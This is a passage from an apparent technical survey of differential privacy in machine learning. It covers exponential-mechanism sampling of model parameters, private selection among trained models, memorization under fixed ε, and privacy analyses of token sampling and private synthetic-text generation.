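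*Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling* (Maciazek, 2026) studies the privacy of releasing one such random function. The theorem of Wang and colleagues doesn't apply because the log-probabilities are unbounded, so Maciazek derives new bounds with a nonzero δ. The bounds show that a record can leak both because it changes the mean and because it makes the random function vary less around the record's location.

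Making the draws more variable hides the first effect but not the second. Even if the variability grows without limit, the pattern of uncertainty still reveals something about where the training points are. Stronger regularisation, which makes the model follow each data point less closely, reduces both leaks. In a membership inference test on ten training points, chosen to favour the attacker, increasing the variability alone left a detectable signal, while increasing the regularisation made the attack perform closer to random guessing.

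Maciazek then measured how much this protection reduces accuracy. The task was to find where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, using 100 noisy observations. The score was the overlap between the estimated and true regions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Noise relative to signal | ε of the most accurate model | Increase in loss when ε < 9 | Overlap, most accurate model | Overlap, one draw with ε < 9 |
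|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2,460 | 116% | 0.949 | 0.841 |
| 0.43 | 270 | 37.7% | 0.916 | 0.828 |
| 1.00 | 36 | 12.0% | 0.871 | 0.797 |
| 1.50 | 22 | 5.9% | 0.844 | 0.765 |

Noisy data need strong regularisation anyway, so making the model private reduces its accuracy less. But ε < 9 is a weak guarantee, and the natural randomness of the most accurate models gave far less protection than that. Maciazek also proves that as the dataset grows, a developer can increase the regularisation at a rate that makes both ε and the prediction error approach zero. All these guarantees assume that the developer chose the model's settings, including the amount of regularisation, without using the private records.

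### Normalizing flows: accuracy without a privacy proof

In 2023, Bridges and colleagues tried to draw the parameters of neural networks from the exponential mechanism's distribution. Their method, ExpM+NF, uses a second neural network called a normalizing flow, which transforms Gaussian noise into candidate parameters for the main model through a series of reversible steps. Because each step is reversible, the developer can calculate the density of the flow's output exactly. Training adjusts the flow to bring this density closer to the exponential mechanism's density, and the developer then publishes one output as the finished model.

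They tested the method on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, by predicting whether a patient would die and whether the stay would exceed three days. The models were logistic regressions with about 2,500 parameters and recurrent neural networks with roughly 15,000 to 100,000. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In every experiment, ExpM+NF kept more than 94% of the non-private model's AUC at ε settings down to 0.001. At 0.001, it was more accurate than DP-SGD at ε = 1.

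However, the setting is only a number in the formula, and ExpM+NF has no privacy proof. A proof through the ε + 2η theorem would require bounding the flow's error for every possible dataset, which Bridges and colleagues could not do.

The accuracy suggests that the flow was not sampling from the intended distribution, and Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that their results may seem "too good to be true". At ε = 0.001 and Δ = 1, a model's summed loss must be 2,000 units lower than another's to make it e times as likely to be drawn, so an exact draw would hardly favour good models. When they plotted a case with only two parameters, the flow had concentrated far too much probability near the best setting, as if ε were much larger.

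The training method helps explain the error. It measures the mismatch at points the flow produces, so it detects little of the mismatch in regions where the flow produces none. Those regions matter for privacy because if an output has a low probability under one dataset but not under another, the ratio between the two probabilities can be enormous.

An inaccurate flow could still be private. A method that ignored the data and always drew from the same Gaussian would have ε = 0, however far that Gaussian was from the intended distribution. Bridges and colleagues therefore also attacked the models directly. They trained 1,000 shadow models, some with and some without each record, and compared the target model's confidence on a record with that of each group. They judged an attack successful if it classified more members than non-members as training records when false positives were rare.

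For logistic regression on the length-of-stay task, the attack succeeded against ExpM+NF at every setting except 0.0001, though slightly less well than against non-private training. It failed against DP-SGD at every setting. On the mortality task, it mostly failed against both private methods, though it may have succeeded slightly against ExpM+NF at a setting of 2. The attack failed even against the non-private recurrent networks, so they gave no useful comparison. A separate audit produced a lower bound of zero for every method.

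The clearest result therefore places ExpM+NF between non-private training and DP-SGD. ExpM+NF is more accurate than DP-SGD at the same nominal ε, but this doesn't show a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because only DP-SGD's ε is a proven limit on privacy loss.

### ExpM-Quad: choosing a utility that is easy to sample

In May 2026, Tran and colleagues proposed changing the utility function instead of improving the sampler. Their method, ExpM-Quad, fine-tunes an existing model whose parameters θ* are already public. It assumes that good parameters for the new task lie close to θ*, where a quadratic function may describe the loss well enough. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records.

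The developer calculates the gradient g of the average loss at θ* and a matrix H that approximates its curvature there. The utility of a new setting is

u(D, θ) = −[(θ − θ*)ᵀg + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*) + ½ λ |θ − θ*|²]

The last term penalises large moves away from θ*. The candidates are all the settings within a distance R of θ*. Putting a quadratic function in an exponent gives a Gaussian, so the mechanism's distribution is a Gaussian cut off at distance R from θ*. The Gaussian is centred at the minimum of the quadratic and has covariance (2Δ/ε) · (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

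The sensitivity bound is

Δ = (2Rḡ + R²H̄) / N

where ḡ and H̄ are the largest gradient and curvature that any single record could have, and N is a minimum dataset size. More records therefore mean less noise. A larger R includes more candidates but also raises Δ.

A poor quadratic fit lowers accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy. The privacy proof requires a fixed candidate set, a valid bound on how far one record can move the utility, and an exact draw, but the utility doesn't have to measure anything useful. If the true loss curves differently from the quadratic, the mechanism will favour the wrong parameters, but ε will be the same. In ExpM+NF, the approximation affects the probabilities of the draw, and the privacy proof depends on those.

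For larger models, Tran and colleagues restrict the draw to a random subspace. They choose a few random directions, draw a position along them, and leave the parameters unchanged in all other directions. The privacy guarantee still holds because they choose the directions without looking at the private data.

They also prove a bound on the accuracy lost in this way, but it is weak. Their main image experiment used 400 directions for a model with 6,722 parameters. Even in the best case, where the curvature is the same in every direction, their theorem guarantees only about 3% of the improvement in utility that the full space would allow, so the support for using small subspaces comes from the experiments.

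### ExpM-Quad against DP-SGD

The image experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Tran and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 clean images and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 images with added noise. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 95.29% of clean test images correctly but only 80.30% of noisy ones.

With 400 directions and a radius of 0.1 or 0.15, ExpM-Quad beat the original network at ε = 1 and approached non-private training at large ε. DP-SGD was more accurate at small ε but improved little beyond ε = 1, and ExpM-Quad overtook it as ε increased. A radius of 0.01 kept the parameters too close to their original values, and a radius of 0.5 required too much noise. These results used squared loss. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, ExpM-Quad was not competitive, probably because the quadratic fit was worse.

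In the medical experiment, the team trained a linear model to predict deaths in intensive care. They trained it on 15,000 cases from eICU, a database covering more than 200 US hospitals, then fine-tuned it on 15,000 cases from MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single medical centre. ExpM-Quad improved on the original model at ε = 5 and above, while DP-SGD's performance stayed flat across all values of ε. Using 20 random directions worked almost as well as using 200.

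ExpM-Quad's advantage thus appears mainly at values of ε that give weak protection. The comparison may also understate what DP-SGD can do. Tran and colleagues attribute DP-SGD's flat results to gradients too small or too noisy for training to progress. But DP-SGD adds relatively little noise at large ε, so a poorly chosen learning rate or clipping length could also explain them.

### Gaps between the proof and the experiments

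The proof for ExpM-Quad defines ḡ and H̄ as maxima over every possible record. The experiments instead used the largest values in the fine-tuning dataset, multiplied by 1.1 to allow for more extreme records. This margin hasn't been proven large enough, so the true ε may be larger than claimed.

Calculating Δ from the private records creates a second problem, which also arises with local sensitivity. Suppose one unusual patient raises the calculated Δ by half. The variance of the noise rises by half in each of the 400 directions, which affects the overall spread of the published parameters. If the edge of the ball has little effect, an attacker who knows all the other records could use this spread to update the odds that the patient's record was included. In a typical case, the odds would rise by a factor of more than 100 million, whereas a nominal ε of 1 should limit the factor to 2.72.

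The developer could solve both problems by setting ḡ and H̄ in advance and shrinking any record's gradient or curvature that exceeds them, much as DP-SGD clips gradients. This would change only the utility function, so it could reduce accuracy but not privacy. The developer also has to choose the radius R without using the private data, because R defines the candidate set. Tran and colleagues suggest using the private gradient and curvature to help choose R, but their proof doesn't cover this.

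The sampling method leaves another gap. The paper describes two ways to draw from the truncated Gaussian. One, rejection sampling, draws from the full Gaussian and redraws whenever the result falls outside the ball. Apart from rounding errors, the accepted draw has exactly the right distribution, so the discarded draws add no privacy loss as long as they and their number stay secret. However, rejection sampling can take a very large number of attempts.

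Every experiment used the alternative, Gibbs sampling, which updates one coordinate at a time while holding the others fixed. Gibbs sampling is a form of MCMC, so its distribution is only approximately correct after any finite number of steps. The published ε values don't account for this error. A proof that did would need a convergence bound that holds for every possible dataset, which should be easier to find for a truncated Gaussian than for a neural network's loss.

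Tran and colleagues also point out that one sampling chain can quickly produce hundreds of candidate models, and they average their accuracy curves across 500 of them. The stated ε covers the release of only one model. Publishing all 500 at ε = 1 each would give a total ε of 500 by simple addition.

Their largest model has 6,722 parameters, and they describe models with millions of parameters as an open challenge, mainly because calculating the curvature takes a lot of computation. VaultGemma, which was trained from scratch with DP-SGD, has about 150,000 times as many parameters.

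## Does a random choice among trained models protect their training data?

Drawing a neural network's parameters from the exponential mechanism is hard because there are so many candidates, but a developer who has already trained 20 models can draw one of them exactly in a fraction of a second. This draw protects only the records that the developer used to score the models. The training records have no privacy guarantee unless each training run was already private.

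### The list of models depends on the data

Suppose a hospital trains 20 models on the same patient records, with different settings and no added noise. It counts how many of 1,000 validation records each model classifies correctly, chooses one with the exponential mechanism at ε = 1, and publishes that model's parameters.

The hospital publishes a parameter file. Removing one patient's row from the training data changes the result of all 20 training runs, so the published file may not be among the 20 candidates on the neighbouring dataset. If it is not, its probability there is zero and no finite ε can hold. The same problem arises in a book poll whose list comes from voters' write-in titles, because removing one voter can remove a title from the list. Announcing only an index, such as "model 7", would avoid this problem, since every index is possible on every neighbouring dataset.

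More randomness in the choice doesn't help. If the hospital picks one of its 20 models by rolling a 20-sided die, the choice is independent of the data and has ε = 0. But if all 20 models have memorized a patient's phone number, the hospital is certain to publish a model that contains it. An attacker could still learn whether the patient's row was used by rerunning the training with and without it. Ordinary training often uses random starting values and batch orders, which can make this attack harder, but nobody has a general bound on how much this randomness hides.

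Non-private models can reveal, almost with certainty, whether their data included a particular record. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on two models that make predictions from tables of records, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, using clinical data on maternal health. The attack used only the models' predictions, and its accuracy on the most exposed record approached 100% for both models, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing between the two models at random would not have protected that record.

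Even the index may reveal something about the training records. The hospital used Δ = 1 because changing one validation record changes each model's count by at most 1. But changing one training record changes the models themselves, and no general theorem rules out a retrained model getting hundreds more answers right or wrong. The worst-case sensitivity is therefore 1,000. With that value and ε = 1, a perfect model would be only 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as one that got every answer wrong.

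### Whose records the choice protects

If the hospital downloads 20 models that others trained on public data and uses its patients' records only to score them, the exponential mechanism's guarantee applies in full, because the candidates are the same whether or not a patient is in the scoring data. With 1,000 patients and ε = 1, the chosen model has at least a 95% chance of being within 12 correct answers of the best one. Under add/remove adjacency, the hospital can drop the 2 from the exponent, as in the book poll, which reduces the 12 to 6.

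Suppose the hospital trained the models on its own patients and scored them on another clinic's patients. The choice protects the clinic's patients with ε = 1, but the hospital's patients have no guarantee unless the training method is also private. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) proves that when a private training run is followed by a noisy validation score, the two datasets are protected separately, the training records by the training method and the validation records by the noise. For a person who appears in both datasets, the two privacy losses add up.

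Splitting the training data limits how many models one record can affect. Suppose the hospital divides 10,000 patients into 20 groups of 500, trains one non-private model on each group and publishes one at random. A patient's row affects only one model, which the hospital publishes with probability 1/20, so the membership advantage is at most 0.05.

Choosing a model at random gives weak protection. In differential privacy terms, it has ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, and this δ is 500 times 1/n, where n is the number of records. The hospital is certain to publish one of the models, and that model can reveal anything about the 500 patients in its group. Choosing by score can weaken the protection further. If one model gets ten more correct answers on public test data than 19 others that are tied, the exponential mechanism at ε = 1 picks it 89% of the time. The upper limit on membership advantage for a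 patient in its group is then at least 0.89.

When the training sets overlap, one record changes several models. If a record is in m of the K training sets and the hospital picks a model uniformly at random, the limit on advantage is m/K. In five-fold cross-validation, each record is in four of the five training sets, so the limit is 0.8. If every model trains on all the data, the limit is 1.

The same counting gives a useful guarantee when every training run is differentially private. If each run has ε = 1, the guarantee for publishing all 20 models is ε = 1 for a record in one training set and ε = m for a record in m of them. The hospital can then choose among the models using public test data without increasing ε. It has to assign each patient to a group without using other patients' records, and a patient whose information also appears in another group's records is less well protected.

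### A setting can leak too

Developers often train many models only to find good hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They then discard these models and train a final one privately with the best settings. The stated ε usually covers only the final run.

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show that the chosen setting can itself reveal private records. They trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial data points, varying how heavily it penalised mistakes. Without outliers, raising the penalty lowered accuracy. After they added eight outliers to one class, accuracy was highest at a penalty of about 8. Anyone who saw the chosen penalty could therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data. The example is artificial and involves eight records rather than one, but it shows that training the final model privately can't undo a leak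 from the search for the best setting.

### Why trying many private models is expensive

Liu and Talwar assume that each candidate comes from a private training procedure with its own ε. They treat the procedures as black boxes, using only their outputs and privacy guarantees. Under this approach, each procedure has to be private. If a developer has only one candidate, the selection rule has to release it, so the result can't be private unless the training was.

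If the developer picks one of these procedures uniformly at random and runs it once, the privacy loss is only ε. The loss grows if the developer runs several and releases the best. Under simple composition, 20 runs at ε = 1 add up to ε = 20, even if the developer then uses the exponential mechanism to choose among them.

Keeping the other 19 models secret doesn't necessarily reduce this privacy loss, as an example adapted from Liu and Talwar shows. Suppose a training run gives a poor model with probability 10% if a patient's row is absent and 27.2% if it is present, a ratio of e, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. The developer runs the training 20 times and, if all 20 results are poor, releases a model of average quality made from public data. Releasing that model reveals that every run failed. The ratios for the 20 failures multiply, so this outcome is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times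 as likely with the row as without it.

This outcome is so rare that a tiny δ could cover its probability. Liu and Talwar give another example in which the privacy loss from releasing the best model still grows with ln(1/δ).

### How random stopping reduces the cost

Liu and Talwar's solution is to hide how many models the developer tried:

1. Pick a setting at random, run the private training and score the model.
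2. With probability s, stop and release the best model so far.
3. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

In the example above, let s = 1/20, so that the developer still makes 20 runs on average. The developer may now release the average model either because many runs failed or because the procedure stopped after a single failure. The probability of releasing it is 0.55% without the patient's row and 1.83% with it, a ratio of 3.3 instead of 485 million.

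The general proof looks at the probability of releasing a particular model x. Let p be the probability that one run produces x, let a be the probability that one run produces something better, and let b = a + p. After j runs, x is the best model with probability (1 − a)^j − (1 − b)^j, which is the chance that no run beats x, minus the chance that every run is worse than x. The procedure stops after exactly j runs with probability s(1 − s)^(j−1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all j gives

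Pr[release x] = s · p / [(s + (1 − s)a) · (s + (1 − s)b)]

The formula no longer contains the number of runs. Each of p, a and b is the probability of an event in a single private run, so changing one record can multiply or divide it by at most e^ε. The formula contains one factor for each of the three, so the released model has a privacy guarantee of 3ε.

The bound on privacy loss falls to 2ε if the developer chooses a good enough score in advance, without using the private records, then trains models until one reaches that threshold and releases it. The probability of releasing x is then p/b, where b is now the probability that one run reaches the threshold, so only two factors, p and b, can change with the training records.

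For 20 settings and ε = 1 per run, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Procedure | Total ε | Limit on membership advantage | ε allowed per run for a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once with a setting fixed in advance | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Release the first model above a fixed score | 2 | 0.76 | 1/2 |
| Stop at random and release the best model | 3 | 0.91 | 1/3 |
| Train all 20 and release the best model | 20 | almost 1 | 1/20 |

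The threshold rule may never finish if no model can reach the threshold. Liu and Talwar therefore add a small probability of stopping after each run and a limit on the number of runs. With a 1% chance of stopping each time, a limit of 300 runs raises the total privacy loss from 2 to 2.1. If one run in ten reaches the threshold, the procedure needs about nine runs on average and returns nothing less than 10% of the time.

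Random stopping also requires more computation. A developer who fixes the number of runs needs 29 for a 95% chance of releasing a model from the top tenth of possible results. Liu and Talwar's bound for random stopping requires s = 0.005, or 200 runs on average, because the procedure has to be unlikely to stop too early. The developer also has to keep the number of runs secret, because if someone learns that there were 20, the privacy analysis for choosing the best of a fixed 20 runs applies instead.

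No general rule can do much better than 2ε. Liu and Talwar prove this using one central dataset and K others, where candidate i is clearly the best on dataset i. With private candidates, each of these datasets can differ from the central one by as few as about (ln K)/(2ε) records. A useful rule has to choose candidate i reasonably often on dataset i. On the central dataset, the K probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one candidate has a probability of 1/K or less. Moving from the central dataset to that candidate's dataset therefore has to raise its probability by a factor of roughly K. If the rule's guarantee is ε̂, then ε̂ · (ln K)/(2ε) has to be about ln K, so ε̂ is about 2ε.

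### Later selection rules

Papernot and Steinke kept the random number of runs but changed its distribution. Their family of distributions has a parameter η and gives a privacy guarantee of (2 + η)ε. Setting η = 1 gives Liu and Talwar's rule, while η = 0 gives exactly 2ε without a threshold. But lowering η makes very short searches more common. With an average of 20 runs, the chance of making only one is 5% at η = 1 and 22% at η = 0.

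They also extended the analysis to training methods with Gaussian noise, where the total ε of 20 runs is less than 20 times the ε of one run. If a training method satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.1, or ε ≈ 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶, then 20 runs have a total ε of about 12.5. Papernot and Steinke's formula for η = 0 and an average of 20 runs gives about 3.9. For a short list of settings, dividing the privacy budget among them may be good enough. The main algorithm in *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) does this.

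*Generalized Private Selection and Testing with High Confidence* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule with a simpler proof. The developer draws a secret number q between 0 and 1, with Pr[q ≤ x] = x^γ. Each setting gets a fixed number of attempts, each of which runs with probability q. The developer then releases the best result, with a privacy loss of at most (2 + γ)ε.

The proof pairs each value of q on one dataset with the smaller value q · e^−ε on its neighbour. The smaller value makes competing training runs less likely to happen, which offsets any increase in their chance of producing a better model than the selected one. The run that produces the selected model is also less likely to happen, by a factor of e^ε, and it may be less likely to produce the same model, by another factor of e^ε. Changing q contributes the last factor, e^(γε).

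A small γ makes q likely to be close to zero, so the developer has to allow many more attempts. Under Cohen and colleagues' theorem, to be 95% sure of beating the median result of a single procedure, the developer must allow up to 40 attempts at a privacy loss of 3ε, but about 24,000 at 2.5ε. When the training runs have a nonzero δ, the total δ also grows with the number of allowed attempts. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) still describes a privacy loss just above 2ε as about the best achievable for private selection.

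These rules assume that every candidate has the same ε, but a developer may want to find the strongest guarantee that still allows acceptable accuracy. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) lets the privacy guarantee depend on which model the developer releases. If the released model came from a procedure with ε_i, the guarantee is 2ε_i + ε′, where ε′ is a number the developer chooses. Suppose the candidates have ε = 1, 2 and 4, and ε′ = 1. Releasing a model from the first procedure gives a guarantee of 3, even if the developer also ran the third. Before the search, however, the developer can promise only the worst case, 9.

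The method uses a shared secret number to skip candidates at random, and it skips those with a larger ε more often, so searching weakly private candidates takes many more attempts. Suppose one run in ten gives a good enough model, and the developer wants to find one with 95% confidence. With ε′ = 1, Ghazi and colleagues' theorem calls for 1,476 attempts for a procedure with ε = 1 and about 94 million for one with ε = 4. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

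For large models, even 20 full training runs may be impractical. For each of their two conventional private baselines, Alrawajfeh and colleagues did 1,980 final training runs and used part of the privacy budget to choose a learning rate before each one. Developers can instead tune a small model and transfer its settings to a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) sets out the privacy accounting for this. Calculations that use only the model's design and the privacy parameters use none of the privacy budget, but any search on private records has its own ε, which the developer has to add to that of the final training run.

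### The same ε, different memorization

Even a correctly calculated ε doesn't determine how much a selected model has memorized. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD and a related private optimizer, using many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. For each combination, they adjusted the noise to give the same ε and δ.

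The experiments used two sizes of GPT-2, trained on about 33,000 Enron emails, and the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, trained on TOFU, a collection of facts about invented authors. The values of ε were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The experiments covered 23 combinations for the small GPT-2, 15 for the large one and 60 for each Llama 2 setting, and repeated the training with different random seeds. They included only models with at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the original, to exclude those that had learned very little.

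For the emails, they searched for the shortest prompt that made a model output a secret, such as a phone number, and compared the prompt's length with the secret's. They also tested whether a model given the first part of a secret would output the rest. For TOFU, they asked the model what genre each author wrote in and measured the share of correct answers.

At ε = 8, some of the 7-billion-parameter models gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for almost none. These models had trained on a version of TOFU expanded with paraphrases to four times its original size. Random seeds explained much less of the difference than the training settings did. The spread grew with ε, model size and dataset size.

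This doesn't contradict differential privacy, because ε = 8 sets only a very loose upper limit on what a model can reveal about a fact as easy to guess as a genre, especially when paraphrases repeat it in several records. But it means that testing one model can't certify another, because a model with ε = 8 may pass a memorization test that a model with ε = 4 and different settings fails.

In regressions on 92 GPT-2 results and 114 Llama 2 results, larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorization. The learning rate had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.51 in the GPT-2 regression, compared with 0.37 for the number of steps and 0.13 for batch size. Practitioners recommend these same changes to improve accuracy at a fixed ε. Yet in a separate test, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its memorization was only −0.05, so developers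 who select models by accuracy can't tell from that alone which candidates memorized the most.

Hu and colleagues tested two explanations. The final models might have different true values of ε, all below the stated one, or they might have the same ε at one δ but different guarantees at other values of δ. They audited the models to estimate each one's privacy loss and found differences, but these had almost no correlation with memorization (−0.13). The cause is still unclear.

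They also propose a way to choose a model that memorizes less. Among models that are accurate enough, the developer should prefer a lower learning rate when the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is the same. If models have the same learning rate and the same product of batch size and steps, a larger batch is better. If several candidates remain after these and similar comparisons, the developer takes the least accurate. In their experiments, this method consistently chose models that memorized less than the most accurate one.

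Training the candidates adds to the privacy loss, as does measuring accuracy or memorization on private records. The comparisons of settings add nothing because they don't use those records. Hu and colleagues follow common practice and don't count the privacy loss from tuning in their stated ε. If the losses are simply added, 60 training runs at ε = 8 each would give a total ε of 480.

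## Does random choice of output tokens protect training data?

Sampling an output token has the form of the exponential mechanism, but on its own it gives training records almost no protection, because nothing limits how much one record can change the model's logits. Developers can create such a limit by averaging logits from many prompts or many models.

### Ordinary sampling as an exponential mechanism

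If a token v has the logit u(v), ordinary sampling draws it with probability proportional to

exp(u(v) / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. At a low temperature the model nearly always writes the token with the highest logit, and a high temperature makes the choice more even. The exponential mechanism uses the weights exp(ε · u / (2Δ)), so the two formulas match when

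ε = 2Δ / T

Here Δ is the most that any logit can change between neighbouring inputs. Doubling the temperature halves ε.

Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, used this match to disguise who wrote a text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to paraphrase sentences and ran it on film and business reviews. In their analysis, every logit lies between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1 and each token has ε = 2/T. By simple composition, the total for a paraphrase of n tokens is nε.

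The neighbouring inputs in this proof are two texts that someone might give to the same model. Any two texts count as neighbours, which is a strict version of the definition called local differential privacy. An attacker who reads the paraphrase can learn only a limited amount about the original text. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so the guarantee does not cover the records used to train it. Mattern and colleagues make the same distinction, describing DP-SGD as protecting training data and their own method as protecting data during inference, when a finished model is in use.

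Suppose the paraphrasing model has memorized a stranger's phone number and sometimes inserts it into its output. If the number is equally likely to appear whichever review the user submits, its appearance reveals nothing about the review, so leaking the number doesn't violate the guarantee.

The reported paraphrases also look too fluent for the stated limit. If all logits lie between 0 and 1, then at T = 1 each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a probability of at most 0.005%, so the output should be close to random strings. But the paraphrases had a lower perplexity than the original film reviews, meaning GPT-2 could predict them more easily. The experiments probably did not enforce the limit as the proof requires.

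Later text-rewriting methods use the same formula and protect the same thing. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (2023) prompts a general-purpose model to paraphrase a document, and its theorem assumes that the model was not pretrained on the private documents. The theorem bounds the total privacy loss by n(b₂ − b₁)/T for logits between b₁ and b₂, but the proof supports only a bound twice as large.

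Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024), in *DP-MLM*, use a model that fills in blanks to replace a text's words one at a time. They tested values of ε from 10 to 250 per token, so a sentence of 20 tokens has a total ε between 200 and 5,000. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting*, rewrite only the sensitive parts of a user's query before it leaves the user's device. Their guarantee covers the parts that a detector marks as sensitive, and the system copies word for word any sensitive text the detector misses.

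### One model and one training record

To protect training records, the neighbouring inputs must be two training sets that differ in one record, each of which produces its own model. Δ is then the largest possible difference between the two models' logits for any token and prompt. If someone proved that one record could never change a logit by more than 0.01, ordinary sampling at T = 1 would have ε = 0.02 per token. Nobody has such a proof for the ordinary training of a large neural network.

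A developer can make Δ finite by clipping the logits, as *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (2024) notes for text rewriting. For example, the developer might replace every logit above 10 with 10 and every logit below −10 with −10. If nothing else is known about a record's effect, the record might move a logit from −10 to 10, so Δ = 20. At T = 1, a single token has ε = 40.

This means that including the record could multiply a token's probability by as much as e⁴⁰, or about 240 million billion. It could make a token with a one-in-a-billion chance almost certain. An exact calculation for GPT-2's vocabulary lowers the worst-case exponent from 40 to about 31, which is no more useful.

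Raising the temperature lowers ε but ruins the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary and logits between −10 and 10, the most that any one token's probability can reach is as follows:

| Temperature | ε per token | Highest possible probability of one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 20 | 30% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 40 | 1 | 0.003% |

At a temperature of T = 2, the model would output the wrong token most of the time, even where only one continuation made sense, and ε would still be 20.

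Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, tried to protect a model's training data by mixing its output with random tokens. With probability λ their system draws a token from the model, and otherwise it picks one uniformly from the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V tokens and an output of n tokens, the guarantee is

ε = n · ln[(1 + (V − 1)λ) / (1 − λ)]

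The fraction is the highest probability a token can have under this scheme divided by the lowest. With the 150,000 tokens in the experiment, ε = 1 for a single token would require λ of about 0.001%, so the model would choose about one token in 87,000.

Majmudar and colleagues tested a model with 2 billion parameters by hiding 15% of the tokens in a text and having the model fill them in. They call the model unusable at a total ε of 50 or less. Their formula implies that a total of 50 covers only about five hidden tokens per text.

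Clipping and mixing both fail because their bounds do not depend on how the model was trained. The bounds would hold even if the two training sets had no records in common, so a small ε would hide the influence of the whole training set. A model that shows no influence from its training writes random tokens. A useful method has to limit the effect of any one record while preserving what many records have in common.

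### Averaging over many documents

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, achieve this by averaging. In their setting, an organisation has a collection of sensitive texts and wants artificial texts that resemble them. It uses an existing model, Gemma 1.1 2B, without any further training:

1. Divide the sensitive texts into separate groups of about s texts each.
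2. Put each text of a group into its own prompt, which asks for something similar, and run the model on all s prompts in parallel.
3. Clip each prompt's logits to the range from −c to c, and average them over the group.
4. Sample one token from the averaged logits, add it to all s prompts, and repeat from the second step.

Before clipping, the method shifts each prompt's logits so that the highest equals c. The shift does not change the probabilities, because it adds the same number to every logit, and it allows c to be about half as large.

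Adding or removing one text affects only one of the s sets of logits, so it moves the average by at most c/s. Putting this into the formula for sampling gives

ε = 2c / (sT)

With c = 10, s = 250 and T = 2, ε is 0.04 per token, so one text can change any token's probability by about 4%. If a token has a high logit for most of the 250 texts, its average logit stays high, and the output still reflects the content those texts share.

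Choosing output tokens at random works better than adding noise to the averaged probabilities, as some earlier methods did. Amin and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.53 for a comparable guarantee, depending on the analysis, which is large for probabilities between 0 and 1. This noise protects the whole distribution, although the system releases only one token drawn from it.

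For a text of 500 tokens, each with an ε of 0.04, simple addition gives a total ε of 20. The exponential mechanism's tighter zCDP bound of ε²/8 is 0.0002 per token, or 0.1 for the whole text. This converts to a total ε of about 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

The total of 2.5 applies to each of the 250 texts in the group. A second group can produce another 500 tokens without increasing that total, because no text belongs to both groups. A collection of 120,000 news articles would make 480 groups, which could yield 240,000 tokens while every article kept a guarantee of about 2.5. If one group produced 1,000 tokens, the total for its texts would rise to about 3.5. The guarantee does not cover Gemma's own training records, so Gemma could still reproduce an article it memorized during pretraining.

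Some tokens cost very little. The system also runs a public prompt that contains no sensitive text, and a noisy test compares its token probabilities with the group's average. If the two are close, the system samples from the public prompt. The privacy loss then grows with the number of private tokens and not with the length of the text. (The calculation above leaves out the cost of the test.)

The public prompt helps most with structured data, where brackets and field names are easy to predict. In an experiment with film records in JSON format at ε = 1 and T = 2, it increased the output from 94 records to 893 and the share that were valid JSON from 81% to 96%.

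Earlier methods of this type had produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable values of ε, while this one produced thousands. It does particularly well when there are few sensitive texts. Amin and colleagues used 1,024 news articles to generate examples at ε = 1, then gave 16 of the generated examples to another model as a guide to classifying news. That model was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% when the examples came from a model fine-tuned with DP-SGD. With much larger collections, the best private fine-tuning still gave better classifiers.

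Amin and colleagues report well-formed text at T = 2 and degeneration only at T = 2.25, but their published settings should produce mostly nonsense at T = 2. The averaged logits lie between −10 and 10, so the best token can have at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of any other. Gemma has 256,128 tokens, so no token's probability can exceed about 8%. The experiments probably differed from the published algorithm in some way, which could also change ε. Lowering T to 1 and doubling the group to 500 texts would remove the problem and keep ε at 0.04, but it would double the computation.

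Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, found another gap between the proof and the code. The proof assumes that each text's group depends only on that text and that the summed logits are divided by a number fixed in advance. The code instead makes groups of equal size and divides by the actual group size, so the stated guarantee for adding or removing a text does not cover it.

### Clipping only what the documents add

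Most of what a logit expresses is not private. A high logit for "the" usually reflects English grammar, which the model knew before anyone gave it a sensitive document. Vinod and colleagues therefore run the model once more without any document, which gives the public logits u_pub. They then clip only the difference that each document makes. For B documents, the logits they sample from are

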